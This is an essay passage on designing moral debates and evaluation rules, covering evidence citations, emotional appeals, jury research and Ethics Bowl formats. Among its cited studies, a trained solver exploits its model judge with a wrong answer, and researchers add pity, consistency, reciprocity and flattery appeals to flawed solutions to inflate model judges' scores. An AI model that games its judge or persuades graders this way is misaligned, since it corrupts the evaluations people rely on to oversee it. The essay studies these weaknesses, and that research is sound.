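A source may sway the judge even if nobody looks at it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how trustworthy each answer was. Some people got answers with no references, and others got answers with one or five. For some of those who got references, the experimenters had taken them at random from earlier participants' questions, so they had nothing to do with the question asked.

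People trusted answers more when they had references, even random ones, though random references raised trust less than relevant ones. Five references raised trust no more than one did. Participants could see a source's address by hovering over its number, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with references, or just under 10 per cent. Those who checked trusted the answer less. Checking may have exposed bad references, or people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

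A debater has an interest in exposing her opponent's bad sources, which nobody has in an experiment like this. She can tell the judge that a reference is about something else, but she has to spend time checking it and more time explaining the problem.

Votes on competing AI answers give conflicting evidence about how carefully people treat references. In *Search Arena* (2025), users of search-based chatbots preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). In one comparison of literature reviews in *OmniScientist* (2025), the number of citations almost decided the vote. But in *SciArena* (2025), where people also voted on answers about scientific literature, they preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found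 that people liked answers with fewer total citations, as long as these were varied, and marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list.

People who know a field may notice when a reference doesn't fit, which would be another reason to leave the factual premises to judges who know the subject. The studies differ in too many other ways for us to tell whether this is true, and none involved judging a moral argument.

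Language models have a similar weakness. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) used a method much like a skill-swap test, labelling one of two answers as an expert's and the other as of unknown origin, then swapping the labels. With GPT-4o as the judge, an answer won 18 percentage points more often with the expert label than without it, or 9 points on the halved scale that Liu and colleagues used for detective stories. Labelling an answer only as human-written made a difference of 7 points before halving. The judges' explanations almost never mentioned the labels, so asking a model judge for reasons would not reveal the problem.

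Warning the judge may not be enough either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites studies in which appeals to authority raised the scores models gave, even with instructions meant to counteract this. Invented references can have the same effect as real ones. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which both human and model judges were swayed by superficial cues, including signs of authority in the form of made-up references.

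### More facts, fewer of them true

Requiring a source for every claim also encourages debaters to make the kind of claim that can be sourced, which happens to be persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports experiments in which almost 77,000 people discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers randomly varied the models' instructions, counted the factual claims in each conversation, and measured people's opinions afterwards. Models that gave more information changed more minds. However, the instructions and training that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

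*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) attributes much of AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders to the same cause. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much it persuaded people, whether the persuader was human or AI. When the researchers restricted how much the AI could write, it was no more persuasive than the humans. The link between claims and persuasion is only a correlation, but the restriction was a direct intervention, and its effect suggests that volume matters a good deal.

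A judge may be right to change her mind after hearing twelve relevant facts, but she can't check them all in the time she has, and the debater who supplies them may not have checked them all either. If each of a debater's claims has an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that three claims are all true is 73 per cent, but for twelve claims it is 28 per cent. A citation rule would do more good if it also capped the number of cited claims, so that the opponent had time to look up each one. However, a cap would make the debater's choice of which facts to cite matter more.

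### Evidence cards in American policy debate

For decades, American school and university debaters have been strongly expected to support their claims with evidence. In policy debate, two teams of two argue for and against a change in government policy, usually on one broad topic for the whole year. They support their claims by reading "cards" aloud. A card starts with a short summary in the debater's own words, called a tag, then gives the author, date and publication, then a passage from the source. A claim supported by a good card normally beats one without evidence, so speakers can't rely on charm alone to win.

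To fit more cards (quoted passages with citations) into a speech, teams underline or highlight the most useful words of each passage and read only those. A careful author's "may, under some conditions, increase" can shrink to "increase". The tag, the debater's short summary of the card, is often stronger than the passage, and a judge listening at speed may remember only the tag. Debaters also learned to talk extremely fast, a practice they call spreading. The fastest exceed 300 words a minute, about twice the speed of ordinary conversation, which puts some 2,400 words into an eight-minute speech. Many judges treat an unanswered argument as conceded, so a team can win by making more arguments than its opponents have time to address.

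Organisers now use evidence rules to address these habits. The National Speech and Debate Association, the main national body for school debating, prohibits inventing evidence and adding or deleting words if this significantly changes an author's conclusion. It prohibits "clipping", in which a debater claims to have read out text that she skipped. It also prohibits presenting a view as the author's own when the author describes it only to reject it. This rule would cover the opponent of kidney sales who quoted half a sentence about regret. Debaters must be able to show the other team the original source, and a team can lose the debate for a serious breach.

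Automatic defeat may not be a severe enough penalty to deter distortion. Suppose a debater with an even chance of winning can raise it to 60 per cent by distorting a card, as long as nobody notices. If opponents catch a proportion c of distortions, and she loses whenever they catch one, her chance of winning is 0.6(1 − c), which is above 50 per cent whenever c is below one sixth. Opponents have more reason to check than the people who talked to Ding and colleagues' chatbot, but if they checked as rarely, distorting a card would still improve her chance of winning.

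Policy debate looks like a case of displacement, in which an advantage in style became an advantage in researching, excerpting evidence and speaking quickly. There seem to be no measurements of how much of the original advantage came back in this form. Some of the change was surely for the better, because a team that wins by reading more about a policy has probably learned something that bears on the answer, while a pleasant voice has no bearing on it. However, large, well-funded squads can produce more cards (quoted excerpts used as evidence) than small ones, and this doesn't make their opponents' case any weaker.

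The habits also spread to Lincoln–Douglas debate, which the Association introduced in 1980 and intended to be a slower contest about values with less emphasis on evidence. At many national tournaments, Lincoln–Douglas debaters now read cards at high speed, including passages of moral philosophy.

### What a debater could cite for a normative premise

It is unclear what a passage of moral philosophy proves when a debater reads it out as evidence. Suppose an advocate of kidney sales must give a source for the premise that consent given out of poverty is still valid. He could cite an opinion poll, a philosopher, a law or someone who has sold a kidney.

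A poll in which 60 per cent of people accept a debater's premise shows what people believe, which matters if the debate is about whether a government may impose a scheme its citizens reject. It is evidence that the premise is true only if most people are likely to be right about such questions and their errors are fairly independent, but people who grew up in the same society may share the same mistake. The result can also depend on the wording, since "compensating donors" and "buying organs from the poor" could describe the same scheme and get very different answers. Even under Irving and Askell's standard, which looks to what people would think on reflection, a poll of people who have heard no arguments doesn't measure the relevant opinions.

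In a debate about kidney sales, the advocate can cite Janet Radcliffe Richards on consent, and his opponent can cite Simon Rippon on pressure. The judge can weigh a borrowed argument without knowing whose it is. But if a debater wants her to believe a conclusion because a philosopher holds it, she needs some reason to think that philosophers get such questions right more often than she does. She can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but there is no agreed record for checking a moral philosopher's conclusions. Expertise still has some value, since someone who has worked on consent for years has probably encountered the obvious objections. If nearly all such experts agreed despite starting from different theories, the judge would have reason to think again before rejecting their view, but they don't agree about kidney sales.

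Quoting a law establishes only what is legal. In a debate over whether to repeal the 1984 American ban on paying for organs, citing the ban as proof that payment is wrong would be circular, and the advocate of repeal could reply that Iran allows payment for kidneys. Laws are more useful for exposing inconsistency. American law lets people sell their blood plasma, so the advocate can ask what makes a kidney different. His opponent might say that the body replaces plasma but not a kidney. Citing the law would then have helped bring out a reason, though it wouldn't have shown that either practice is morally permissible.

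A seller who says "I felt I had no choice" is a good source on what the sale was like for her. Unlike the invented tenant Maria, she is a real person, and her account may help a judge understand how bad the harm is. But it doesn't show how many sellers feel the same, or that the state should have stopped her. A debater with a hundred interviews to choose from will also pick the one that suits him, and the quotation checker would only confirm that he quoted it accurately. Organisers could reduce this advantage by choosing a few interviews at random from the whole collection and giving them to both sides.

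Requiring a source for every moral premise would favour views that already have prestige. Most statute books supported slavery in the eighteenth century, but that did not make an opponent's defence of the slaves' humanity any better or worse. It seems wiser to require debaters to report other people's views accurately, but let them use moral premises that no one has held before. Organisers could also withhold the name of each argument's author until the judge has assessed the argument.

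Researchers could test how much citing an authority affects verdicts by adding "a professor of ethics argues that" first to the case for kidney sales and then to the case against, with every other word unchanged. If professors of ethics deserve some deference, the label can add some support to a moral claim, so a shift in verdicts would not be due entirely to rhetoric. But the label would be equally true of both cases, since each side can find a professor who supports it.

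## Limiting emotional appeals

A debater who quotes a kidney seller accurately can still appeal to emotion by reading the quotation in a breaking voice. Organisers who want to stop this have a precedent in the Areopagus, the Athenian court that tried deliberate killings. Aristotle reports in the first book of the *Rhetoric*, from the fourth century BC, that the court forbade speakers to talk about anything outside the subject. He thought this was a sound law because moving a judge to anger, envy or pity is like bending a ruler before measuring with it.

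Aristotle thought law courts needed limits on emotional appeals more than political assemblies did. He argued that citizens in an assembly listen critically because they are deciding about their own interests, while jurors are deciding about somebody else's affairs and may give in to whichever speaker pleases them more. Someone judging a debate about kidney sales is usually in the jurors' position, since she is unlikely to need a kidney or the money from selling one.

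Speakers found ways around the rule. Lysias wrote a speech for a man on trial before the Areopagus for wounding a rival named Simon. The defendant tells the court that Simon once beat up his commanding officer and that the generals publicly dismissed Simon from the army. He then says he could tell many more such stories but the court's law forbids it, leaving the judges to imagine them.

The rule Aristotle describes bars irrelevant material, so it still allows upsetting facts that are relevant. Organisers who want to limit emotional appeals in particular can screen material before the judge sees it, forbid certain kinds of plea, tell the judge to disregard an appeal she has heard, or have someone rewrite both speeches in neutral prose.

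### Screening the material

Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a trial judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. The drafting committee described unfair prejudice as a tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, commonly an emotional one. The jury sees the evidence in a close case, because the danger must substantially outweigh the value.

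Lawyers often argue about whether jurors should see photographs of murder victims. In *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006) gave 102 mock jurors the same murder case with gruesome photographs, neutral photographs or none. Jurors who saw the gruesome photographs were angrier with the defendant than those who saw none, and gave the prosecution's evidence more weight. Jurors who saw either kind of photograph convicted more often than those who saw none, so some of the effect on verdicts may have come from seeing pictures at all. Other mock-jury experiments have found no difference in verdicts.

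Salerno (2017) found in *Seeing Red* that gruesome photographs increased convictions when they were in colour, apparently by causing disgust, but not when they were in black and white. A referee might therefore be able to remove much of a picture's emotional force, while keeping most of its information, by showing it in black and white. This works only if the colour isn't itself evidence, as it may be when the debaters disagree about whether a seller's wound was infected.

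Screening upsetting evidence requires two people, because a judge who excludes a photograph will still remember it. In a jury trial, the judge screens the evidence and the jury decides the case. The judge knows what the prosecution has to prove, so she can tell when a picture adds little. If the defence admits how the victim died, for example, the jury may not need to see the wounds. A referee in a moral debate has no fixed list of what each side must prove. How badly people suffer is usually part of the question, so almost any upsetting evidence will have some value as proof.

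### Forbidding a plea

Most American courts forbid lawyers to make a "golden rule" argument, which asks jurors to imagine themselves in the injured person's place and award the sum they would want. Courts object that jurors would then decide as if they were parties to the case. The ban mainly covers arguments about damages, and courts disagree about whether it also applies to arguments about fault.

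Moral philosophers view this kind of argument more favorably. R. M. Hare held that anyone who makes a moral judgement must be willing to accept it from the position of every person it affects. A debater follows this method, at least in part, by asking a legislator to imagine owing three months' rent and being offered money for a kidney, or to imagine spending four hours on a dialysis machine three times a week. A complete ban on such appeals would therefore exclude a respected way of reasoning about what people owe each other.

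The courts' objection is strongest when a speaker asks jurors to put themselves in only one person's place. Organisers could require a debater who asks the judge to imagine being the seller to ask her to imagine being the patient as well. A referee could easily enforce this rule because such requests use recognisable words, but a debater could just as easily avoid it by telling a story instead. Most listeners will put themselves in the place of Maria, the tenant whose landlord tells her what a clinic pays, even though her story contains no such request.

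### Telling the judge to disregard it

Judges usually tell jurors to ignore any inadmissible evidence they have heard. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to disregard it did not reliably remove the effect. Giving them a reason for the ruling seemed to help.

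Whether people disregard something they are told to ignore can depend on the reason they are given. In an experiment by Kassin and Sommers (1997), mock jurors read about a murder trial that included an incriminating recording of a telephone call. They ignored the recording when the judge excluded it for being barely audible. When the judge excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally, it still made them more likely to convict. They seem to have disregarded the recording only when they thought it was unreliable.

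An instruction to ignore something can also draw attention to it. In a 1950s experiment by the University of Chicago Jury Project, mock juries awarded an injured plaintiff an average of about $37,000 when they learned that the defendant was insured, and about $46,000 when the judge also told them to disregard the insurance. Only 30 juries took part, so much of the difference may be due to chance.

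A kidney seller's truthful account of her regret is more like the recording excluded as illegal than the one excluded as inaudible. The judge believes the account and thinks it matters, so she will probably see an order to ignore it as a technicality. Organisers could instead tell her what is wrong with relying on it, for example that the debater picked this seller from a hundred. The jury studies mostly concern facts about a case, so they are weaker evidence about whether judges can ignore a pleading tone, which adds no fact to set aside.

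### Giving models the same instruction

Designers of AI debates often put a similar instruction in the judge's prompt. Kenton and colleagues told every judge in their mathematics experiment to ignore persuasive language, but the solver trained without a critic still learned to exploit its judge. In one late example, it had to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. It took a shortcut to a wrong answer, 128, and called its derivation easy to follow. The solution made no appeal to pity or fear, but the judge accepted it. Since every judge received the instruction, the experiment doesn't show whether the solver would have fooled its judge more often without it.

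Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, gave a similar instruction to six model judges, telling them to disregard "rhetorical flourishes" and consider only the substance. The judges assessed 60 debates on policy motions, such as whether G20 countries should share a carbon market, and were unanimous in 38.3 per cent of them. The side opposing the motion won 71.7 per cent of the debates, although the researchers had tried to write balanced motions and had each model argue both sides about equally often.

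If both sides were equally likely to win, a result this lopsided would occur only about once in a thousand such sets of debates. The opposing side may have had better arguments on these six motions, or the judges may have favoured rejecting proposals. Prasad and Nguyen could not tell which, and did not base their main findings on the verdicts. Like Kenton and colleagues' experiment, their study had no group of judges without the instruction.

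Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, compared judges with and without such an instruction. They wrote solutions to mathematics problems with deliberate errors, then added one of seven kinds of persuasion. To plead for pity, for example, they wrote that the solution might have limitations but had taken considerable effort in difficult circumstances. To appeal to consistency, they claimed that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. Model judges scored each solution from 0 to 5.

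Across four judges and six sets of problems, the appeal to consistency raised scores in 22 of 24 comparisons, and an appeal to reciprocate the writer's effort with a fair mark raised them in 23. The appeal to pity raised scores in only seven comparisons and often lowered them, possibly because it began by admitting that the solution had weaknesses. A rule against appeals to pity would have removed the least effective of the seven appeals.

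The researchers then told one judge to ignore any attempt to persuade it and to grade only the quality of the solution. This partly reduced the effects of pity and consistency, but did not work against the appeal to reciprocity or against flattering the judge as a model that values logic. The test used only one judge and one set of problems. In the main experiment, pity had raised that judge's average score on those problems only from 3.57 to 3.58, so there was hardly any effect of pity for the instruction to remove. All the judges in the study dated from spring 2025 or earlier, and current models may respond differently.

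Asking the judge to reason step by step before scoring made it more susceptible to persuasive language, because that language carried over into its reasoning. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning reduced a different bias, the preference for answers with headings, bullet points and bold type. One judge's score on the paper's measure of this bias fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and another's fell from 0.68 to 0.49. Reasoning may lead a judge to pay less attention to an answer's layout but more to the writer's claims about the answer. Designers therefore can't assume that a remedy for one kind of influence will work for another.

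### Rewriting both sides in neutral prose

If rhetorical flourishes are removed before a judge sees an argument, she doesn't have to ignore them. *Judging the Judges* recommends either giving all answers the same format before a model compares them or telling the model to disregard format. People chose the formatted version of an answer 57 per cent of the time, while four of the five model judges chose it between 73 and 97 per cent of the time. Software can remove bold type without changing the argument, but rewriting the sentences is more likely to change it.

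American courts can limit emotional appeals by letting the jury hear a plain statement of fact, agreed to by both sides, in place of the evidence. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), a defendant offered to admit that he had a previous conviction so that the jury would not learn what it was for. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have accepted the offer. But it added that prosecutors may normally prove their case with evidence of their own choosing, because "a syllogism is not a story" and a bare statement may carry less weight than the facts deserve.

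A neutral version of Maria's story might read, "Some tenants in arrears may experience pressure to sell." It leaves out the name, the landlord and the clinic, as intended, but it also leaves out that the pressure will return next Friday even though Maria has refused. An editor who doesn't see why that matters will cut it as descriptive detail. The editor also has to choose a name for the policy, and both "compensated donation" and "organ sale" favour a side.

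A language model that rewrites speeches may add its own slant. *CLEAR* (2025), an evaluation of how models rewrite arguments, cites earlier findings that text from language models tends to be more positive in tone than human writing. It warns that this could even turn an argument against something into an argument for it. A speech against kidney sales would therefore be at greater risk of distortion than one in favour. Organisers could let each debater check their rewritten speech for changes of meaning, but debaters would then use the check to restore their most effective lines.

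To find out whether rewriting an argument removes rhetoric or reasons, researchers have to separate form from content. Suttle and Lillis (2026) do this for legal arguments in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, assuming that such cases have no uncontroversial right answer. Stronger and weaker language models wrote arguments for each side, and other models decided the cases. They examine how much verdicts depend on the quality of the advocate, and how much of this effect comes from the arguments' legal content and how much from their rhetorical form.

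A judge whom no argument can move is as bad as one who always agrees with the more convincing advocate. Rewriting speeches in neutral prose could make it harder for good arguments to move a judge. Suppose a gifted advocate and a clumsy one debate kidney sales, and an editor rewrites both speeches. If the gifted advocate no longer does better, the editor may have removed only his style, or she may have made both speeches so vague that the judge can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Researchers could find out which by removing an important argument from one speech and checking whether verdicts still change.

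### Stories against arguments

Studies of charitable giving give mixed support to the idea, often assumed by people who want to ban stories from debates, that stories always persuade people more than arguments do. In *Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) tested a picture of one child in need against a philosophical argument for helping distant strangers. Both increased donations, with no significant difference between them. Combining the appeals did not work significantly better than using either alone.

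Schwitzgebel, McVey and May got a different result in *Engaging Charitable Giving* (2022). In four experiments, a story about a child whose life had improved because of donations led people to give about a dollar more on average. The philosophical arguments did not clearly increase giving by themselves. The two studies used different texts, and some arguments may be better written than others. Both studies also measured donations, and a person can be moved to give without changing her mind about what she ought to do.

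The line between a story and an argument is also hard to draw. Lindauer and colleagues based their argument on Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and could save her by getting muddy. Readers presumably feel something for that child, but they are also asked to explain why distance should matter. A rule against invented cases about suffering people would exclude Singer's pond and many other examples philosophers use to test moral principles.

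Warning people about the pull of a story may only make them less generous. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, taught some participants that people give more to an identified victim than to victims who appear only as statistics. These participants then gave less to the identified victim, but no more to the statistical ones. If judges of a kidney debate reacted the same way, a warning would weaken the side with the more moving case without helping the judges take the other side's numbers seriously.

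### What a judge may miss

Suppose a man who sold his kidney says he lies awake because he can no longer lift the sacks he used to carry for a living. If he says this calmly, the judge may conclude that he has adjusted, but if he weeps, she learns something about how bad the loss is for him, which bears on whether the law should have let him sell.

In *Economic and Health Consequences of Selling a Kidney in India* (2002), Goyal, Mehta and colleagues surveyed 305 people in Chennai who had sold a kidney, and 79 per cent said they would not recommend it to others. A judge can conclude from this that the man is not unusual among these sellers, though an Indian market with poor protection for sellers is weak evidence about a well-regulated public buyer. She also needs to know what the 79 per cent would say about their lives and how much that should count against a patient's extra years, which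 the figure doesn't show.

Some emotions deserve more trust than others. The bioethicist Leon Kass argued in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997) that disgust can express a moral understanding that people cannot fully put into words. Martha Nussbaum thinks disgust is an especially poor guide for law, because people have so often felt it towards groups they wanted to exclude. A judge's revulsion at the thought of a price list for organs is a reason to hesitate if Kass is right, but a debater who provokes it is exploiting a prejudice if Nussbaum is right. A rule that excludes disgust but admits compassion therefore favors one side in the debate over selling kidneys.

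### Who loses under a rule of calm

Rules that limit emotional appeals may favour some speakers over others. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) that people tend to mistake a calm manner for objectivity, so they discount speakers who sound angry or hurt. Universities and professions train people in calm argument, and those without the training can seem unreasonable even when their reasons are good. Young wanted public discussion to make room for rhetoric and personal stories.

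In *Against Deliberation* (1997), Lynn Sanders cited research on American juries, in which men and people with higher-status jobs tended to talk more. In her view, the people least likely to argue in a way that others recognise as rational and moderate are often those whom others already ignore. She proposed giving more weight to testimony, in which people describe their own situation in their own words without first having to look for common ground.

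The people most likely to sell a kidney are poor, while those most likely to debate kidney sales are surgeons, economists and philosophers. If organisers forbid tears and anger, a seller has to describe what happened to his own body in the detached tone that surgeons use routinely but he has never had to practise.

John Stuart Mill raised a different objection in *On Liberty* (1859). Responding to the proposal that people should be free to express any opinion if they do so temperately, he argued that people want to stop invective and sarcasm only when someone uses them against the prevailing opinion. Someone who uses them to defend it may even win praise for honest zeal. In a country that bans kidney sales, for example, a referee might accept "trade in human flesh" as a description but object to "a law that kills patients" as inflammatory.

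A study of simulated debaters suggests that limits on emotional appeals might also affect political views unequally. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025), language models with invented personas argued about 131 everyday moral conflicts, such as disputes between relatives. Personas on the libertarian left used more emotional appeals, while authoritarian ones relied more on authority. A ban on only emotional appeals would therefore have restricted the libertarian left more. But the personas may only reproduce stereotypes, and a language model rated the arguments, so real people with these politics may not argue in the same way.

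### Asking what an appeal supports

These objections are strongest against a rule that penalises any display of feeling. A narrower rule, suggested by the Areopagus rule, would let the opponent ask what premise an emotional passage supports. The debater who told the story about the sacks could answer that it supports the claim that losing a kidney can end a labourer's working life. The opponent could then ask how often this happens, or argue that a good scheme would exclude labourers. If the debater can't name a premise, the judge has a better reason to give the passage no weight than the fact that it was emotional.

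Under this test, a seller may weep and a surgeon may stay calm. The test also gives the judge a specific reason to discount an appeal, and having such a reason seems to have helped jurors. But a trained debater will be better at naming premises than the seller, so organisers might let someone else answer for him. The test also does not settle how much weight a relevant story deserves.

Organisers can also admit testimony from people on both sides. American law came to allow this in death penalty hearings, through statements about a murder victim's life and family. In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the Supreme Court barred such statements, partly because some families would be less articulate than others about an equally severe loss. It overturned that rule in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), reasoning that defendants could already present almost any sympathetic evidence about themselves. The change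 let both sides appeal to sympathy, but less articulate families were still at a disadvantage.

Hearing equal numbers of witnesses from each side can also mislead a judge. If she hears one kidney seller who would recommend the operation and one who would not, she may think sellers are evenly divided, when in Chennai about four out of five would not recommend it. Choosing witnesses at random would avoid this on average, but small samples are unreliable. If organisers drew three sellers from that group, all three would advise against selling about half the time, so the judge should also hear the overall figure. Patients waiting for a kidney need a hearing of their own, because a sample of sellers leaves them out.

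Young and Sanders's argument also has a limit, since telling a story well is a skill. A debater with a drama coach may tell a kidney seller's story more effectively than the seller could, and a quiet person with a strong case may welcome a rule that stops her opponent from shouting. Mill's objection is easier to test. Organisers could give referees pairs of equally harsh sentences, one from each side of the kidney debate, and count how many they strike out from each side. A referee who mostly strikes out sentences against the existing law is enforcing the rule in the way Mill feared.

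Mill thought the worst offences in a debate were suppressing facts, misstating the elements of a case and misrepresenting the other side, all of which a speaker can do calmly. He added that people constantly do these things in good faith, so it is rarely possible to condemn them for it.

### Calm persuasion

In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, an experimenter could shift verdicts with four tactics, including jargon and extra length, that did not appeal to strong emotion. A rule against emotional appeals would not have prohibited any of them. Simulated debaters also seem to use fewer emotional appeals over time without a rule. As the moral debates in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* went on, the models appealed less often to emotion and to their own credibility, and became more confident in their answers.

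Confidence can persuade as well as emotional appeals can, and it may be no better as evidence. In 61.7 per cent of Prasad and Nguyen's debates between different models, both debaters privately put their own chance of winning above 75 per cent. The debaters' average estimate rose from 73 per cent after the opening speeches to 83 per cent after the closing ones, although they had read their opponents' objections in between. Either debater could easily have misled a judge who had learned to distrust emotional appeals but not confidence.

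The choice of examples also matters more when debaters must stay calm. A debater who may not plead for a seller can still mention the labourer who lost his work rather than the shopkeeper who paid off her debts, and describe him in a single flat sentence. The instructions for Prasad and Nguyen's debaters ranked named examples and specific statistics as the strongest evidence, so a well-chosen case would have counted as substance. The judge may feel as much pity as she would have after an emotional plea, and may be less likely to notice that the debater intended it.

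A gifted debater can also sound impartial. He might say that reasonable people disagree about kidney sales, then summarise the case against them in a fair-sounding way but leave out Rippon's argument about people who refuse to sell. His opponent, whose brother sold a kidney, objects angrily to the omission. If the organisers have told the judge to distrust anger, she may side with the debater on the one point where he has misled her.

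To test whether limiting emotional appeals makes judges rely more on how reasonable a speaker sounds, researchers could run a skill-swap test with and without the limit. They would need two kinds of advocate, one who excels at moving an audience and one who excels at sounding reasonable. If the limit made verdicts follow the moving speaker less and the reasonable-sounding speaker more, it would have replaced some emotional persuasion with a manner that judges find harder to question.

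## Scoring, turn order and judging panels in formats used for ethical questions

Teams of students earn points for sounding reasonable in Ethics Bowl, a competition in which they discuss moral problems in front of judges. According to Vazquez and Prinzing's *The virtues of Ethics Bowl*, Robert Ladenson started it at the Illinois Institute of Technology in 1993, and a version for American high schools followed in 2012. The organisers designed its rules for moral argument, whereas courts and reading experiments have other purposes.

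### An Ethics Bowl match

College teams receive 15 or 17 short cases well before a competition, but no questions about them. They have to work out for themselves what is morally at stake, according to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Reflections on the Intercollegiate Ethics Bowl*. The National High School Ethics Bowl (NHSEB) works in much the same way. The first half of a match, as set out in NHSEB's *How Ethics Bowl Works*, goes like this:

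1. A moderator announces one of the cases and asks a question about it that neither team has seen.
2. Team A confers for up to two minutes, then presents its answer for five or six minutes.
3. Team B confers, then comments on the presentation for three minutes.
4. Team A confers again and replies for three minutes.
5. The judges, usually three of them, question Team A for ten minutes.

The teams then change roles and discuss a second case.

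iNFOnews' *From debate to dialogue* describes an Ethics Bowl match on whether it is ever ethical to clone a pet. A team from Nashville argued that people should adopt one of the millions of homeless animals instead, that a pet can't consent, that the clone might have unknown health problems, and that people need to confront death. Their opponents didn't have to defend cloning, because Ethics Bowl doesn't assign sides. Under Northeastern University's *Guide to Scoring*, a responding team may accept the other team's conclusion but reject its reasoning, add reasons of its own, or raise an objection that calls for a small revision.

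### What the judges reward

High school judges score the presentation on whether it is clear and systematic, addresses some central moral dimensions of the case, and shows awareness of opposing views and responds to them. They also score the commentary, the reply, the answers to the judges' questions, and how respectfully each team behaves. Under the *Guide to Scoring* from the Association for Practical and Professional Ethics (APPE), college judges use a scale from 1 to 10, with up to five "spirit points" for respect. APPE tells them to disregard clothes, appearance, volume and eye contact, and not to mark a team down for a conclusion they reject.

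A responding team can earn credit for pointing out what the presenters omitted. If a team defended a public buyer of kidneys without mentioning people who refuse to sell, its opponents could raise Rippon's argument about them. Opponents often can't raise such omissions under the rules that split a case into sub-claims.

Presenters in Ethics Bowl don't have to answer every point. They choose the ones they think most pressing, and the judges decide whether they chose well. Speakers therefore have little reason to copy policy debaters, who gain by making more arguments than their opponents can answer. Research counts only if it deepens understanding of the case.

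A judge's own moral views are hard to keep out of the scores. Manitoba Education's rubric for high school matches gives top marks to a team with a thorough understanding of the ethical and moral dimensions of a case. A judge who thinks kidney sales are mainly about consent may think a team that focused on human dignity missed the point, and another judge may think the opposite. Both can sincerely ignore the team's conclusion and still give the team different scores. Northeastern University warns judges against the related mistake of filling in missing steps in an argument because they already agree with its conclusion.

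Teams can also learn to look thoughtful, for example by raising an objection they know how to answer, praising it generously and then answering it. Ladenson hoped students would learn to see an opposing outlook "from the inside", but judges can assess only what the team says. Spirit points directly reward a collegial tone, so they favour students who have practised it.

Judges score how well each team discusses the question and do not rule on the question itself. Two teams could both support a public buyer of kidneys, or both oppose it, and one of them would still win. A legislator could not learn from the scores whether to permit kidney sales.

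### Do the scores track reasoning?

There is little evidence that these rules work as intended. Vazquez and Prinzing, who research the effects of Ethics Bowl, knew of no systematic study of what it does for students. In April 2022 they surveyed 62 students at the national high school championship. All 62 said taking part had improved their critical thinking, and 90 per cent said it had changed their ethical and political beliefs, mostly a little or moderately.

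These finalists were describing their own progress, and there was no comparison group. Vazquez and Prinzing also gave them a questionnaire on intellectual humility, and nobody scored below the midpoint. They suspected this was because speakers at the championship often praise humility. If students describe themselves as humble in a setting that rewards humility, teams may do the same in front of judges.

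The two researchers then began a larger study that followed participants and non-participants at the same schools through the 2022–23 season. It could show whether students who join become more reflective than their classmates, but not whether they were already more inclined to become so. Both studies measured the students, and neither tested whether two judges who watch the same match give similar scores or whether better arguments earn higher scores.

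Researchers could test both without much expense. They could script a match, record a fluent team and a halting team performing it, then record it again with the teams' parts swapped, and show each recording to different judges. If a part's score depended on which team performed it, the judges would be rewarding delivery despite their instructions.

### Lincoln–Douglas debate

In Lincoln–Douglas debate, two students are assigned opposite sides of a resolution. Each normally states a value, such as justice, and a criterion for deciding which side serves it better. A debater defending kidney sales might name autonomy as her value and respect for informed consent as her criterion. Her opponent might name justice and propose judging policies by their effect on the worst off.

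The two then argue about which value should decide the matter and what follows from it. This is an advantage because judges who accept the same premises can still disagree about how much each one matters. But a clever debater who persuades the judge that only the worst off count may win before anyone has said much about patients.

Speaking times also matter. The student arguing for the resolution speaks for six minutes and answers questions for three. Her opponent speaks for seven minutes and is questioned in turn. She then has four minutes for rebuttal, her opponent has six, and she finishes with three. Both students speak for 13 minutes in total, but she has only four minutes to answer a seven-minute speech, which can be very difficult if her opponent talks fast.

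Over a tournament, most debaters argue both sides of the resolution. This comes close to a skill-swap test, in which the stronger debater switches sides to see whether the verdict changes. A tournament can identify the best debater only if good debaters tend to win on either side. The more strongly they do, the less a single win is evidence about whether the resolution is true. Tournament records might therefore show how closely verdicts follow skill, although skilled debaters probably also find better reasons.

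Deaton (2026), in *CPP and Ethics Bowl*, objects to assigned sides. One of his examples is whether a court should let an AI-generated likeness of a murder victim "testify" at the killer's sentencing. He writes that a debate competition would typically toss a coin to decide each team's answer, then have the teams defend it by any means necessary. *The Bowl*, from PLATO, an organisation that promotes philosophy in schools, likewise describes speech and debate as training in rhetoric, in which the speaker's own opinion hardly matters.

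The Resources for Research Ethics Collection recommends assigning people a position to defend because this helps them understand views they don't hold, though critics dislike assignment because it makes people argue for such views. In *Optimal Deliberation*, Bächtiger and Wyss argue that disputation is better suited to pursuing knowledge, but expect ordinary discussion to be better at including everyone.

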